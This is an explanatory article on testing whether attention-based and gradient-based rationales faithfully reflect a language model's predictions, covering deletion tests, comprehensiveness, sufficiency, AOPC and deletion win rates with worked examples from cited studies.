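# Deletion win rates as a test of attention-based and gradient-based rationales

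## What is a rationale, and when is it faithful?

A rationale is a set of words from a text that is meant to explain a language model's conclusion about that text. When a model labels a film review positive, for example, the rationale might be the two or three adjectives that supposedly led to the label. A rationale is faithful if the model relied on those words. Researchers can't check this directly, so they often delete words from the text and see how the model's answer changes. One such check is the deletion win rate, which is the share of random word sets of the same size that the rationale beats in a deletion test.

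Researchers often compute rationales from a model's attention weights or its gradients. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares these two kinds of rationale by win rate across seven language models and reports the main published figures.

### How a language model classifies a text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. The model processes text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one is split into several. The course text *Tokenizers* gives the example of "unforeseen", which becomes "un", "fore" and "seen". Length alone doesn't determine whether a word is split, since the example vocabulary in Columbia University's *COMS 4705* keeps "undoubtedly" whole but splits "bestest". Strictly speaking, a rationale is therefore a set of tokens, so it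 can contain part of a word.

Inside the model each token becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model looks up in a table with one entry per token. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the list has 4,096 numbers. Everything the model does afterwards is arithmetic that starts from these lists. (Gradients, as a source of rationales, measure how the prediction responds to tiny changes in them.)

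A language model can classify a text by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin give the model an unfinished statement about the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The more probable word is the classification. Researchers call these candidate answers label words. A class can have several label words, and software such as *OpenPrompt* (2021) combines their scores into one score for the class. Basu and Chakraborty put their texts into a similar template, which begins with the instruction "Classify sentiment" and ends with "Sentiment:".

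The prediction score is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. Suppose a model puts 0.39 on "positive", 0.11 on "negative" and the remaining half on words that are neither. The first two become 0.78 and 0.22 when rescaled to add up to one, so the answer is "positive" with a score of 0.78. The score is more useful than the answer for testing rationales because it can change when the answer doesn't. If deleting some words lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.60, the answer is still "positive", but those words evidently affected the prediction.

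Some experiments instead use an encoder such as BERT, which turns a text into one vector per token rather than continuing the text. Researchers train the encoder on labelled examples to give a probability for each class. The prediction score is the probability of the predicted class.

### From importance scores to a rationale

An attribution method scores each input token by its importance to the prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes the scores for n tokens as a list (a₁, …, aₙ). A long list of scores doesn't explain much by itself, so the usual next step is a top-k cut, which keeps the highest-scoring fraction k of the tokens and drops the rest. The tokens that remain are the rationale. Basu and Chakraborty keep the top 20 percent (k = 0.2) in their main experiments.

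Their worked example is the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model classifies as positive with a score of 0.78. Attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive", and those two words are the rationale. (The example is looser than the experiments. Two words out of five make 40 percent, and a strict 20 percent cut would leave one.)

The researcher chooses the cutoff, and nothing in the model corresponds to it. A 20 percent rationale includes irrelevant words if the model relied on a single word, and omits words that mattered if it relied on half the review. The size of the rationale also varies greatly with the length of the text. The same cutoff keeps about three tokens of a sixteen-token sentence pair and nearly fifty words of a typical long film review.

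Confusingly, "rationale" can also mean the words that people have marked in a text as supporting the correct label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) use the term this way in *ERASER*, where they assembled a benchmark of texts with such marks. These are better called human rationales, since no model helped choose them.

### Faithful and plausible

Basu and Chakraborty also give a gradient-based rationale for the same review, consisting of "a" and "movie". Nearly everyone would find "gorgeous" and "seductive" more plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Readers can't tell from the two rationales alone which is faithful.

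The difference between the two properties is clearest when a model has learned a spurious cue, meaning a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, describes a well-known case. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity got 94 percent of unseen messages right. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as the words that mattered. "Posting", which is part of the message header, appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. This rationale makes no sense as an account of what makes a message atheist, but it seems to be a good account of the classifier. A rationale made of religious vocabulary would have looked far more sensible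 and hidden the fault.

Film reviews have the same problem. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) found that linear classifiers treated "romantic" as a strong sign of a positive review and "horror" as a strong sign of a negative one. A linear classifier adds up one weighted term per word, so anyone can read off which words it relied on. If it labels a review of a horror film negative, a faithful rationale may well have to include "horror", even though the word only names a genre. Checking faithfulness is almost a routine calculation for a linear model, but it is a research problem for large language models because we can't read off what they relied on in the same way.

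A rationale that is plausible but not faithful is more dangerous than one that is faithful but not plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, it gives the judge a reason to rely on the model that has nothing to do with how the model works.

An explanation can be useful to people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight is random. The improvement comes from a correlation between how sensible the highlights look and whether the model is correct, so it isn't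 evidence of faithfulness.

Faithfulness also doesn't imply that the model reasoned well. The "Posting" rationale, if it is faithful, reflects a bad way of sorting messages, and Basu and Chakraborty warn that a model may rely on spurious correlations and still have a faithful rationale. Even when every word in a rationale is sensible, the rationale leaves out what the model did with those words. An example in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) pairs the premise "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with the claim "There are ten children playing". People mark "five" and "ten" as the words that make the claim false. A model could depend on exactly those two words because it compared the number of children, or because it answers "contradiction" whenever two different numbers appear. The rationale would be the same,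 and equally faithful, in both cases.

### The datasets

Several datasets of labelled text recur in this research. SST-2 consists of short film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. IMDB uses the same two labels for 50,000 much longer reviews, which average 233 words according to *CORE* (2022). AG News contains news items, each labelled with one of four topics. BoolQ pairs yes/no questions with long Wikipedia passages, which average 3,583 tokens in the version that DeYoung and colleagues prepared.

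Each example in the fifth dataset, e-SNLI, has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The examples are short, averaging about sixteen tokens. They come from an older dataset, SNLI, and the "e" stands for the explanations that annotators added, including marks on the words that justify the label.

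SNLI also contains spurious cues. Its makers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label, and the workers fell into habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It could not judge whether a hypothesis followed from its premise, yet it got 67 percent of the test examples right, compared with 34 percent for always giving the most common label. One cue was negation, because an easy way to contradict a sentence is to write that nobody is doing what it describes. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the training data, all in examples labelled contradiction. A newer model trained without the premises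 reached 61.6 percent.

For a classifier that has picked up this habit, the faithful rationale for a contradiction may be the single word "nobody". DeYoung and colleagues note that e-SNLI annotators had to mark at least one word in each of the two sentences whenever the label was contradiction, so a rationale that exposes the shortcut will look incomplete next to theirs. These shortcut results concern classifiers that learned the task from SNLI. A general-purpose model that is only prompted may or may not share the habit, and we can't tell which from its accuracy on the task.

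### Why the evidence has to come from behaviour

No list exists of the words a large language model used for each prediction, so researchers can't test a rationale by comparing it with one. People can't supply the list either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. They would also exclude the correct labels, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and a test that relies on the right answer drifts back towards what people think the model should have done. Sun notes that the decision process can't be observed directly, so researchers use proxies, and different proxies rest on different assumptions.

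The most common proxy is to change the input. A rationale is a claim that certain words mattered more than the others, and one can test it by erasing those words and checking whether the prediction changes, or by erasing the others and checking whether it stays the same. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) applies this test to the newsgroup task, with a different classifier. The classifier gives one message a 0.58 probability of being about atheism. According to the survey, removing the word "Posting" lowers that to 0.43, below one half, so a single word of header text decides how the message is classified. The test doesn't require looking inside the classifier or judging which words ought to matter.

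However, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that words contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. In the film review, if the model needs only one admiring adjective to be confident, deleting "gorgeous" may barely change the score because "witty" and "seductive" remain, and the same would be true of deleting either of the others. Tested one at a time, all three would look unimportant, although the prediction depends entirely on the three together. Deleting the whole rationale at once partly avoids this problem, but not if the top-k cut left out one of the three.

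Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model did, so a thorough search will always find an input on which the two diverge. They ask instead for measures of degree, which might be high for one model and task and low for another. The fall in the prediction score seems to be such a measure, but it is hard to interpret by itself because deleting almost any words lowers the score somewhat. A drop of 0.15 is informative if random deletions of the same size lower the score by 0.02, but much less so if they lower it by 0.14.

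## How do attention weights and gradients produce a rationale?

A deletion test removes a rationale from a text, and selecting that rationale requires a score for every token. Attention weights and gradients can both provide these scores. The model computes attention weights while it processes a text, whereas gradients take a further calculation that runs backwards from the prediction to the input. Neither comes as one number per token, so researchers have to make several choices before they can keep the highest-scoring 20 percent of tokens as the rationale.

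### The attention formula

A language model processes a text in layers, and each layer updates a vector at every token position. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. For each position the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The query at one position and the key at another give an attention score, which is higher the better the two match. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. For a query q, the weight on token i is

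λᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / [exp(q·k₁/√d) + … + exp(q·kₙ/√d)]

where kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of the vectors. The output is λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, a sum of the value vectors in which each token counts according to its weight.

Suppose the text is "a gorgeous movie" and the three scores, after division by √d, are 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.09 for "a", 0.67 for "gorgeous" and 0.24 for "movie". A one-token rationale would be "gorgeous". Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each extra point multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 2.7, so a few tokens often get most of the weight even in a long text.

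### From many weights to one score per token

A real model repeats this calculation many times. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads that compute their own attention weights in parallel. Every position therefore has 1,024 sets of weights, and the researcher has to decide which of them to use.

Basu and Chakraborty average attention weights over all layers and heads. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, take the weights from the last layer only. Averaging treats all heads alike, although they have different functions. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* identifies some heads that retrieve relevant information from the prompt and others that store facts about entities. If only a few heads matter for judging a review, averaging dilutes their weights with those of the rest. Basu and Chakraborty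 acknowledge that particular layers or heads might be more informative.

Attention scores also depend on the query position. The natural choice is the last position in the prompt, because that is where the model predicts the label word. Averaging over all positions favours early tokens, because each position in a model of this kind can attend only to itself and earlier positions. For example, if there are three tokens and each position spreads its weight evenly, the first position gives all its weight to the first token, the second gives half to each of the first two, and the third gives a third to each. The averages are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so the first token scores over five times as high as the last only because it comes first. Basu and Chakraborty mention layers and heads when they describe their averaging, but not the query position.

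Attention rollout, an alternative to averaging, multiplies the weights of successive layers together to trace information back to the input (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*). If the last position puts 0.5 of its weight on the third position in one layer, and the third position puts 0.8 on the first token in the layer below, that route contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first token's score.

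### Why a high weight need not mean a large effect

Attention weights in later layers apply to positions rather than to words. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "movie" already contains information from "gorgeous", so a high weight on "movie" may be due to the adjective. Rollout is an attempt to correct for this.

A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, which the model multiplies by the attention weight. In the three-token example, suppose each value were a single number, 0.1 for "gorgeous" and 2 for "movie". "Gorgeous" would then contribute 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.07. "Movie" would contribute 0.24 × 2, or 0.48, which is about seven times as much despite its lower weight.

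Attention weights also have no sign, so a word that counts against the prediction can have as high a weight as one that supports it. One of Huang and Chan's examples is a negative review containing the phrase "very little positive". If a method scores only "positive" highly, the rationale for the negative label is a word that, on its own, would suggest a positive label.

Some tokens get large attention weights but carry almost no information. A head's weights must add up to one, so even when a text contains nothing useful for the head to retrieve, the weight has to go somewhere, and in many models most of it goes to the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector is often small, so the large weight adds little to the output. If the sink is a special start-of-text marker, the researcher can leave it out of the ranking, but if it is an ordinary word, it may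 end up in the rationale. In a prompt that opens with an instruction, as Basu and Chakraborty's does, the sink is probably the marker or part of the instruction rather than part of the review.

Finally, attention is only part of the model. You et al. point out that attention-only scores, including rollout, ignore the value vectors, the feed-forward networks that transform each position's vector between attention steps, and the residual connections that carry a vector past the attention step unchanged. They cite earlier work in which models performed surprisingly well with attention patterns that stayed the same regardless of the text, which suggests that predictions depend heavily on other parts of the model.

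### Gradients

A gradient covers the whole path from input to prediction. For token i, with embedding xᵢ, it is the derivative of the prediction score s:

gᵢ = ∂s/∂xᵢ

A token's gradient is a list of numbers as long as its embedding. Each number is the rate at which the score would change with a very small change in the corresponding number of the embedding. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all tokens.

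There are two common ways to reduce the list to one score. Saliency takes its norm, meaning its length as a vector, and ignores direction. Input×Gradient multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. The two can disagree. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Saliency | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
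| gorgeous | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.4 |
| movie | (2, −1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | −0.1 |

Saliency ranks "movie" first, while Input×Gradient ranks "gorgeous" first. Saliency measures how sensitive the score is to changes in a word's embedding in general. Input×Gradient gives a signed estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, which is closer to what a deletion test does.

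Basu and Chakraborty call their second method "gradient" and do not specify the reduction, so it is unclear whether their gradient win rates describe saliency, Input×Gradient or some other variant. Huang and Chan's results suggest that this could matter. In one of their tests, they deleted tokens in steps of 5 percent, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked how likely the model's answer was to flip. Higher values are better. For Llama 3.1 8B, saliency did worse than random scores on SST-2 and IMDB, while Input×Gradient did better. On SST-2, saliency got 0.274, random scores got 0.287 and Input×Gradient got 0.306. On IMDB, they got 0.168, 0.177 and 0.193, respectively. The gaps are small, and for the other model, Mistral 7B, the two reductions were nearly level.

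### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how the model's score responds to a very small change in the input, whereas deleting a word is a large change. This difference matters most when the score is saturated, meaning that small changes to an input barely affect the score even though the score depends on that input.

A toy score has three inputs, "gorgeous", "witty" and "movie", each worth 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The score is the sum of the two adjectives, capped at 1, plus a tenth of "movie", so it is 1.1 when all three words are present. The adjectives then add up to 2, well above the cap, so a slight change in either has no effect and both gradients are zero. The gradient for "movie" is 0.1. A one-word gradient rationale would be "movie", although removing it lowers the score by only 0.1 and removing both adjectives lowers it by 1.

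Gradients also shrink when a prediction is confident, because a probability close to one can rise very little. With two classes, this multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, about 0.17 at a score of 0.78 and 0.002 at 0.998, so the ranking stays the same and the rationale is largely unaffected. But saturation inside the model, as in the toy example, can change the ranking.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points instead of one. The researcher picks a baseline input x′, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moves from it to the real input x in a straight line. The score for each number in the embeddings is

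IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

which is the distance travelled times the average gradient along the way. In the toy example, the adjectives reach the cap halfway. Each has a gradient of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so each scores 0.5, and "movie" scores 0.1. The three scores add up to 1.1, exactly the difference between the full text and the baseline.

Integrated Gradients is less dependable in practice. The result depends on the baseline, and most points on the line from the baseline to the input are mixtures of embeddings that match no actual text. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods by comprehensiveness, the fall in the prediction score after removing the top-scoring tokens. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Integrated Gradients scored 0.47 for Gemma 2 2B, against 0.03 for Input×Gradient, but for Qwen 2.5 1.5B it scored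 0.03 against 0.43. Basu and Chakraborty left Integrated Gradients out for models with seven billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory.

### Self-repair in the softmax

Edin and colleagues found that attention has a related problem called self-repair, in which one part of a network makes up for the loss of another. In their example, three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Removing the first token's attention score makes the softmax move its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Removing only the second token's score has no effect either. If both scores are removed, the weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0.

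The gradient misses the two tokens for the same reason. Write cⱼ for the effect on the final output of a unit of weight on token j. The derivative of the output with respect to that token's attention score aⱼ then simplifies to

∂z/∂aⱼ = λⱼ × (cⱼ − the weighted average of all the c's)

In the example, c is 1 for the first token and the weighted average is also 1, so the gradient is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0. The gradient is close to zero whenever the tokens that share the attention have similar effects. A change in the first token's value would still alter the output, so the gradient loses only the part of the tokens' influence that passes through the queries and keys.

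To test whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest attention scores separately and then together. Removing both together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals. Their remedy, GIM, changes only the backward pass. It recomputes the softmax so that the weights are more even, treats the model's normalisation factors as constants, and scales down gradients where the model multiplies quantities together. For Llama 3.1 8B on FEVER, comprehensiveness rose from 0.46 with Input×Gradient to 0.69 with GIM. They caution that evening out the weights also affects the gradient in other ways, so they can't say that correcting self-repair caused the improvement.

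Edin and colleagues use Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad to argue that a token can be important even if removing it changes nothing. If two soldiers fire at once and either shot would kill, both are responsible, even though the prisoner would still have died if only one had fired. The argument seems right as an account of what the model used, but when either of two tokens is enough to produce the prediction, a test that deletes them one at a time would give neither credit.

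### Why compare these two?

Attention and gradients are cheap, and both come from the model itself, with no second model and no altered texts. Huang and Chan timed several methods on IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | How it gets its scores | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weights from an ordinary run | 0.31 |
| Saliency | One backward pass | 0.63 |
| Input×Gradient | One backward pass | 0.63 |
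| Integrated Gradients | Gradients at 16 points | 6.45 |
| ReAGent | Repeated replacement of tokens, using a second model | 17.50 |
| Value Zeroing | Repeated runs with token representations set to zero | 45.20 |

Basu and Chakraborty sample 500 texts per dataset. At this rate, saliency would take about five minutes to process them, and Value Zeroing would take more than six hours.

Another reason to prefer attention weights and single-point gradients in a deletion test is that they are computed from the unaltered text, so it is an open question whether they predict the effect of deletion. A method that scores tokens by removing them and measuring how the prediction changes already does largely what the test does. However, attention weights and gradients both require access to the model's internals, which rules out models that companies offer only as a service.

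### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers highlighted words by attention weight long before they tested whether the highlights were faithful. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that for attention to be a faithful explanation, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested BiLSTMs, older networks that read text in both directions, with a single attention step near the end.

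The test of the first condition compared token rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, τ averaged about 0.39 on SST-2's parent dataset, 0.37 on IMDB, and only about 0.1 on a task of sorting hockey from baseball messages. The gradient measure was in effect Input×Gradient without its sign, with the attention weights held fixed. That could have biased the comparison, but scores from leaving out one word at a time gave similar results. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ rose to 0.65–0.69 on the same three datasets, as would be expected if mixing between positions is a large part of the problem.

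For the second condition, Jain and Wallace looked for alternative attention weights. In one negative film review, the model's original weights highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. They argued that the two words can't both be the one responsible for the prediction, and that highlighting either is therefore misleading.

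Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but not their argument from alternative weights. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, but Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the new ones. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, so finding alternative weights is unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers *an* explanation, which the existence of another doesn't refute.

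They proposed four tests of their own. The first fixes all attention weights at the same value and retrains the model. On AG News this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention hardly affects performance there, so the dataset can't show whether attention explains predictions. The second test retrains the model with different random seeds to measure how much attention weights vary anyway. The third gives the learned weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On IMDB this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the BiLSTM's. The fourth trains whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did, and the simple network scored only 0.700 with them. The results show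 that attention weights contain information about which words are useful for a task, but not that they identify the words behind a particular prediction.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should use attention for this purpose when saliency methods exist. The main argument for saliency is that it measures how the output depends on the input through the entire model, while an attention weight describes one step. Their summary of the debate includes Serrano and Smith's finding that attention often misses the representations that matter most. They take Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained alternatives as a sign that attention isn't always faithful. They also describe a training method that lowers the attention weight on chosen tokens while the model demonstrably still relies on them.

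Much of this evidence doesn't transfer directly to current language models, which have hundreds of attention heads rather than one. The view that raw attention can't be assumed to be faithful has lasted, and Huang and Chan still cite Jain and Wallace for it. But the case for using gradients as the default has weakened. Jain and Wallace treated disagreement with gradients as evidence against attention, while noting that gradients were not a sufficient standard either. Given saturation and self-repair, a low correlation between attention and gradients shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. Leaving out one word at a time doesn't fully settle this, because it also misses words that can substitute for each other. It is now more useful to compare each method with the model's behaviour, for a particular model and task.

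### Combining the two

Attention weights lack a sign and ignore the value vectors, and a gradient can supply both. Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, scores token i in a given layer as

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × (w·vᵢ))

where w is the gradient of the predicted token's raw score with respect to the output of the attention step. A token scores highly if it has a large weight and its value vector pushes the output towards the prediction. Tokens that push the other way get zero. Huang and Chan replace the softmax weights with a more even version, so that a few tokens don't take everything, and add up the scores over several layers. The method takes 0.32 seconds per text, about as long as attention alone.

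Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM by randomly zeroing token embeddings. Higher-scoring tokens were more likely to be zeroed, and the expected number of zeroed tokens was fixed in advance. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but its lead on one was only 0.520 to 0.517, and its lead on the other came entirely from BoolQ. Without that dataset, plain attention has the higher average. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each model and dataset by its score on the same measure, which gave their method an advantage. In their ordinary deletion test, attention alone beat Grad-ELLM on Mistral, 0.302 to 0.271.

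Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens. Its AttnLRP version splits the relevance equally wherever the model multiplies two quantities, such as attention weights and values. You et al. show that the result can depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, multiplying the first two numbers first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6.

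CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the values. In a comparison with AttnLRP on BERT, CP-LRP agreed better with the effect of leaving out one word at a time, while AttnLRP did better when words were removed cumulatively in order of importance. The two tests ranked the methods differently even though both involve removing words from the input.

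## How is a deletion win rate computed?

The deletion win rate builds on older tests in which researchers remove words from a text and measure, in several ways, how much the prediction changes.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness for tests that remove the rationale and sufficiency for tests that keep only the rationale. Let x be the full text and R the rationale. Write s(T) for the probability that the model, given some text T, assigns to the answer it originally gave for x. Then

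comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R)

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a score of zero means the rationale is fully sufficient.

Both tests can be run on the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". The scores of 0.78 for the full text and 0.72 for "gorgeous seductive" come from the example in ICE, and the other scores are invented.

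| Rationale | Text without it | Score | Comprehensiveness | Rationale alone | Score | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous, seductive | a witty movie | 0.70 | 0.08 | gorgeous seductive | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| a, movie | gorgeous witty seductive | 0.77 | 0.01 | a movie | 0.53 | 0.25 |

The two adjectives do better on both measures. But their comprehensiveness is only 0.08, because "witty" remains after they are deleted and keeps the model's score high. Either measure can also be negative. DeYoung and colleagues note that negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the rationale, which is odd if the rationale was the reason for the prediction.

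The two tests can disagree completely, as an extreme case from written reasoning shows. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had 16 language models reason in steps before answering, then removed one step at a time or gave the model one step alone. On film reviews, removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88.3 percent of the time, while a single step was enough to recover the answer only 1.6 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, the figures were 0.1 percent and 98.2 percent. Someone who only removed steps would conclude that nearly every step matters to o4-mini and almost none matters to GPT-5.4, and would miss that almost any single step is enough for GPT-5.4 but almost none is for o4-mini.

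### Averaging over several cutoffs

Both measures need a rationale with a set number of tokens. DeYoung and colleagues first set this number to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This is simple, but the result depends on one threshold, so they also average the results over several thresholds.

The average comes from research on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked regions of an image by importance and replaced them one after another with random pixel values, starting with the most important. They called their measure the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With L steps it is

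AOPC = [d₀ + d₁ + … + d_L] / (L + 1)

where d_k is the fall in the score after k regions are gone. The result is then averaged over all images. A ranking that puts the important regions first makes the score fall early, so most of the terms are large.

Texts vary too much in length for a fixed number of steps to work well, so DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. In a film review of 233 words, these are about 2, 12, 23, 47 and 117 words. If the score falls by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12 and 0.24, the AOPC is 0.48 / 6 = 0.08. The divisor is six because the formula includes d₀, which is always zero. For sufficiency, they keep only the same top percentages and average the falls in the same way.

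Percentage cutoffs are hard to apply to short texts. In a sixteen-token e-SNLI pair, 1 percent is about a sixth of a token and 5 percent is less than one token, so several of the five cutoffs may select the same token, or none, depending on how the software rounds.

### Deletion curves, insertion curves and decision flips

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) plot the score against the fraction of the image removed and measure the area under this deletion curve. A small area is good because it means the score fell early. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so the score should rise early and a large area is good.

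For the film review, suppose attention ranks the words in the order "gorgeous", "seductive", "witty", "movie", "a", and the gradient ranking is the reverse. Most of the scores are again invented, but they are consistent with the table above.

| Words removed | Attention order | Score | Gradient order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.78 | none | 0.78 |
| 1 | gorgeous | 0.75 | a | 0.78 |
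| 2 | seductive | 0.70 | movie | 0.77 |
| 3 | witty | 0.53 | witty | 0.72 |
| 4 | movie | 0.51 | seductive | 0.66 |
| 5 | a | 0.50 | gorgeous | 0.50 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.63 for attention and 0.71 for gradients, so attention has the better deletion curve. The gradient column read from bottom to top is also the insertion curve for attention, because adding words in one order produces the same texts as removing them in the opposite order. An insertion curve therefore measures sufficiency at every cutoff, and a deletion curve measures comprehensiveness.

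This symmetry holds only if researchers remove and add material in the same way. Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted regions to a constant value but added pixels to a blurred copy of the image, because the classifier might label an oval patch on a blank canvas a balloon. Adding words to an empty text carries a similar risk, since a few isolated words can suggest something that the whole text doesn't.

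Other researchers count how many items they have to remove before the model changes its answer, which is called a decision flip. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the highest attention weight down and compared this ranking with others, including a random one. If another ranking often needed fewer removals to flip the decision, attention had failed to put the decisive items first. They left the text intact and removed items by setting their attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to one, so the result concerns the internal vectors that attention combines rather than the words themselves.

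Counting flips needs no cutoff, but it ignores any change in the score that leaves the answer the same, and some texts never produce a flip. In the film review, the score falls only to 0.50 even when every word is deleted, so "positive" never becomes the less likely answer. Serrano and Smith had to exclude such texts from their analysis.

### Why a raw score misleads

Random deletions also lower the score, by amounts that vary greatly between datasets. DeYoung and colleagues ran their tests on randomly ranked tokens and averaged the results over ten runs. Keeping only the random tokens lowered the score by 0.330 on film reviews and 0.487 on e-SNLI. Removing them lowered it by 0.058 on film reviews and 0.081 on e-SNLI. On BoolQ, with a different and much weaker model, removing random tokens changed the score by an average of 0.000. A comprehensiveness of 0.08 would therefore be no better than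 chance on e-SNLI but clearly better than chance on BoolQ.

AOPC depends on the model as much as on the dataset. Suppose two models score a text of two words. Model A gives a score of 1 only if both words are present, and 0 otherwise. Model B gives a score of 1 if at least one word is present, and 0 otherwise. When the words are removed one at a time, A's score falls by 1 at the first step, so its AOPC is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. B's score falls by 1 only at the second step, so its AOPC is (0 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.33. These values are the same for every ranking of the words, so comparing AOPC across the two models would make A's rationales look twice as faithful as B's even if the rankings were identical.

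*Normalized AOPC* (2024) generalizes this argument. The highest and lowest AOPC any ranking could reach depend on how the model works, and a score is hard to interpret without those limits. Rescaling each score by the limits solves this, but finding them takes a lot of computation. The paper also notes that many influential studies had compared raw AOPC scores across models.

ICE reports a case in which the units are steps of written reasoning instead of tokens, and a comprehensiveness of 0.95 went with a win rate of 0.19. A fall of 0.95 is close to the largest possible and would normally be taken as excellent evidence of faithfulness, yet the selected steps beat only 19 percent of the random sets. Removing almost any steps probably ruined the answer, much as removing a single step usually did for o4-mini. If every removal makes the score collapse, the selected steps have almost no room to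 do better than random ones, and a tie doesn't count as a win. The low win rate therefore need not mean that the selected steps mattered less than the others.

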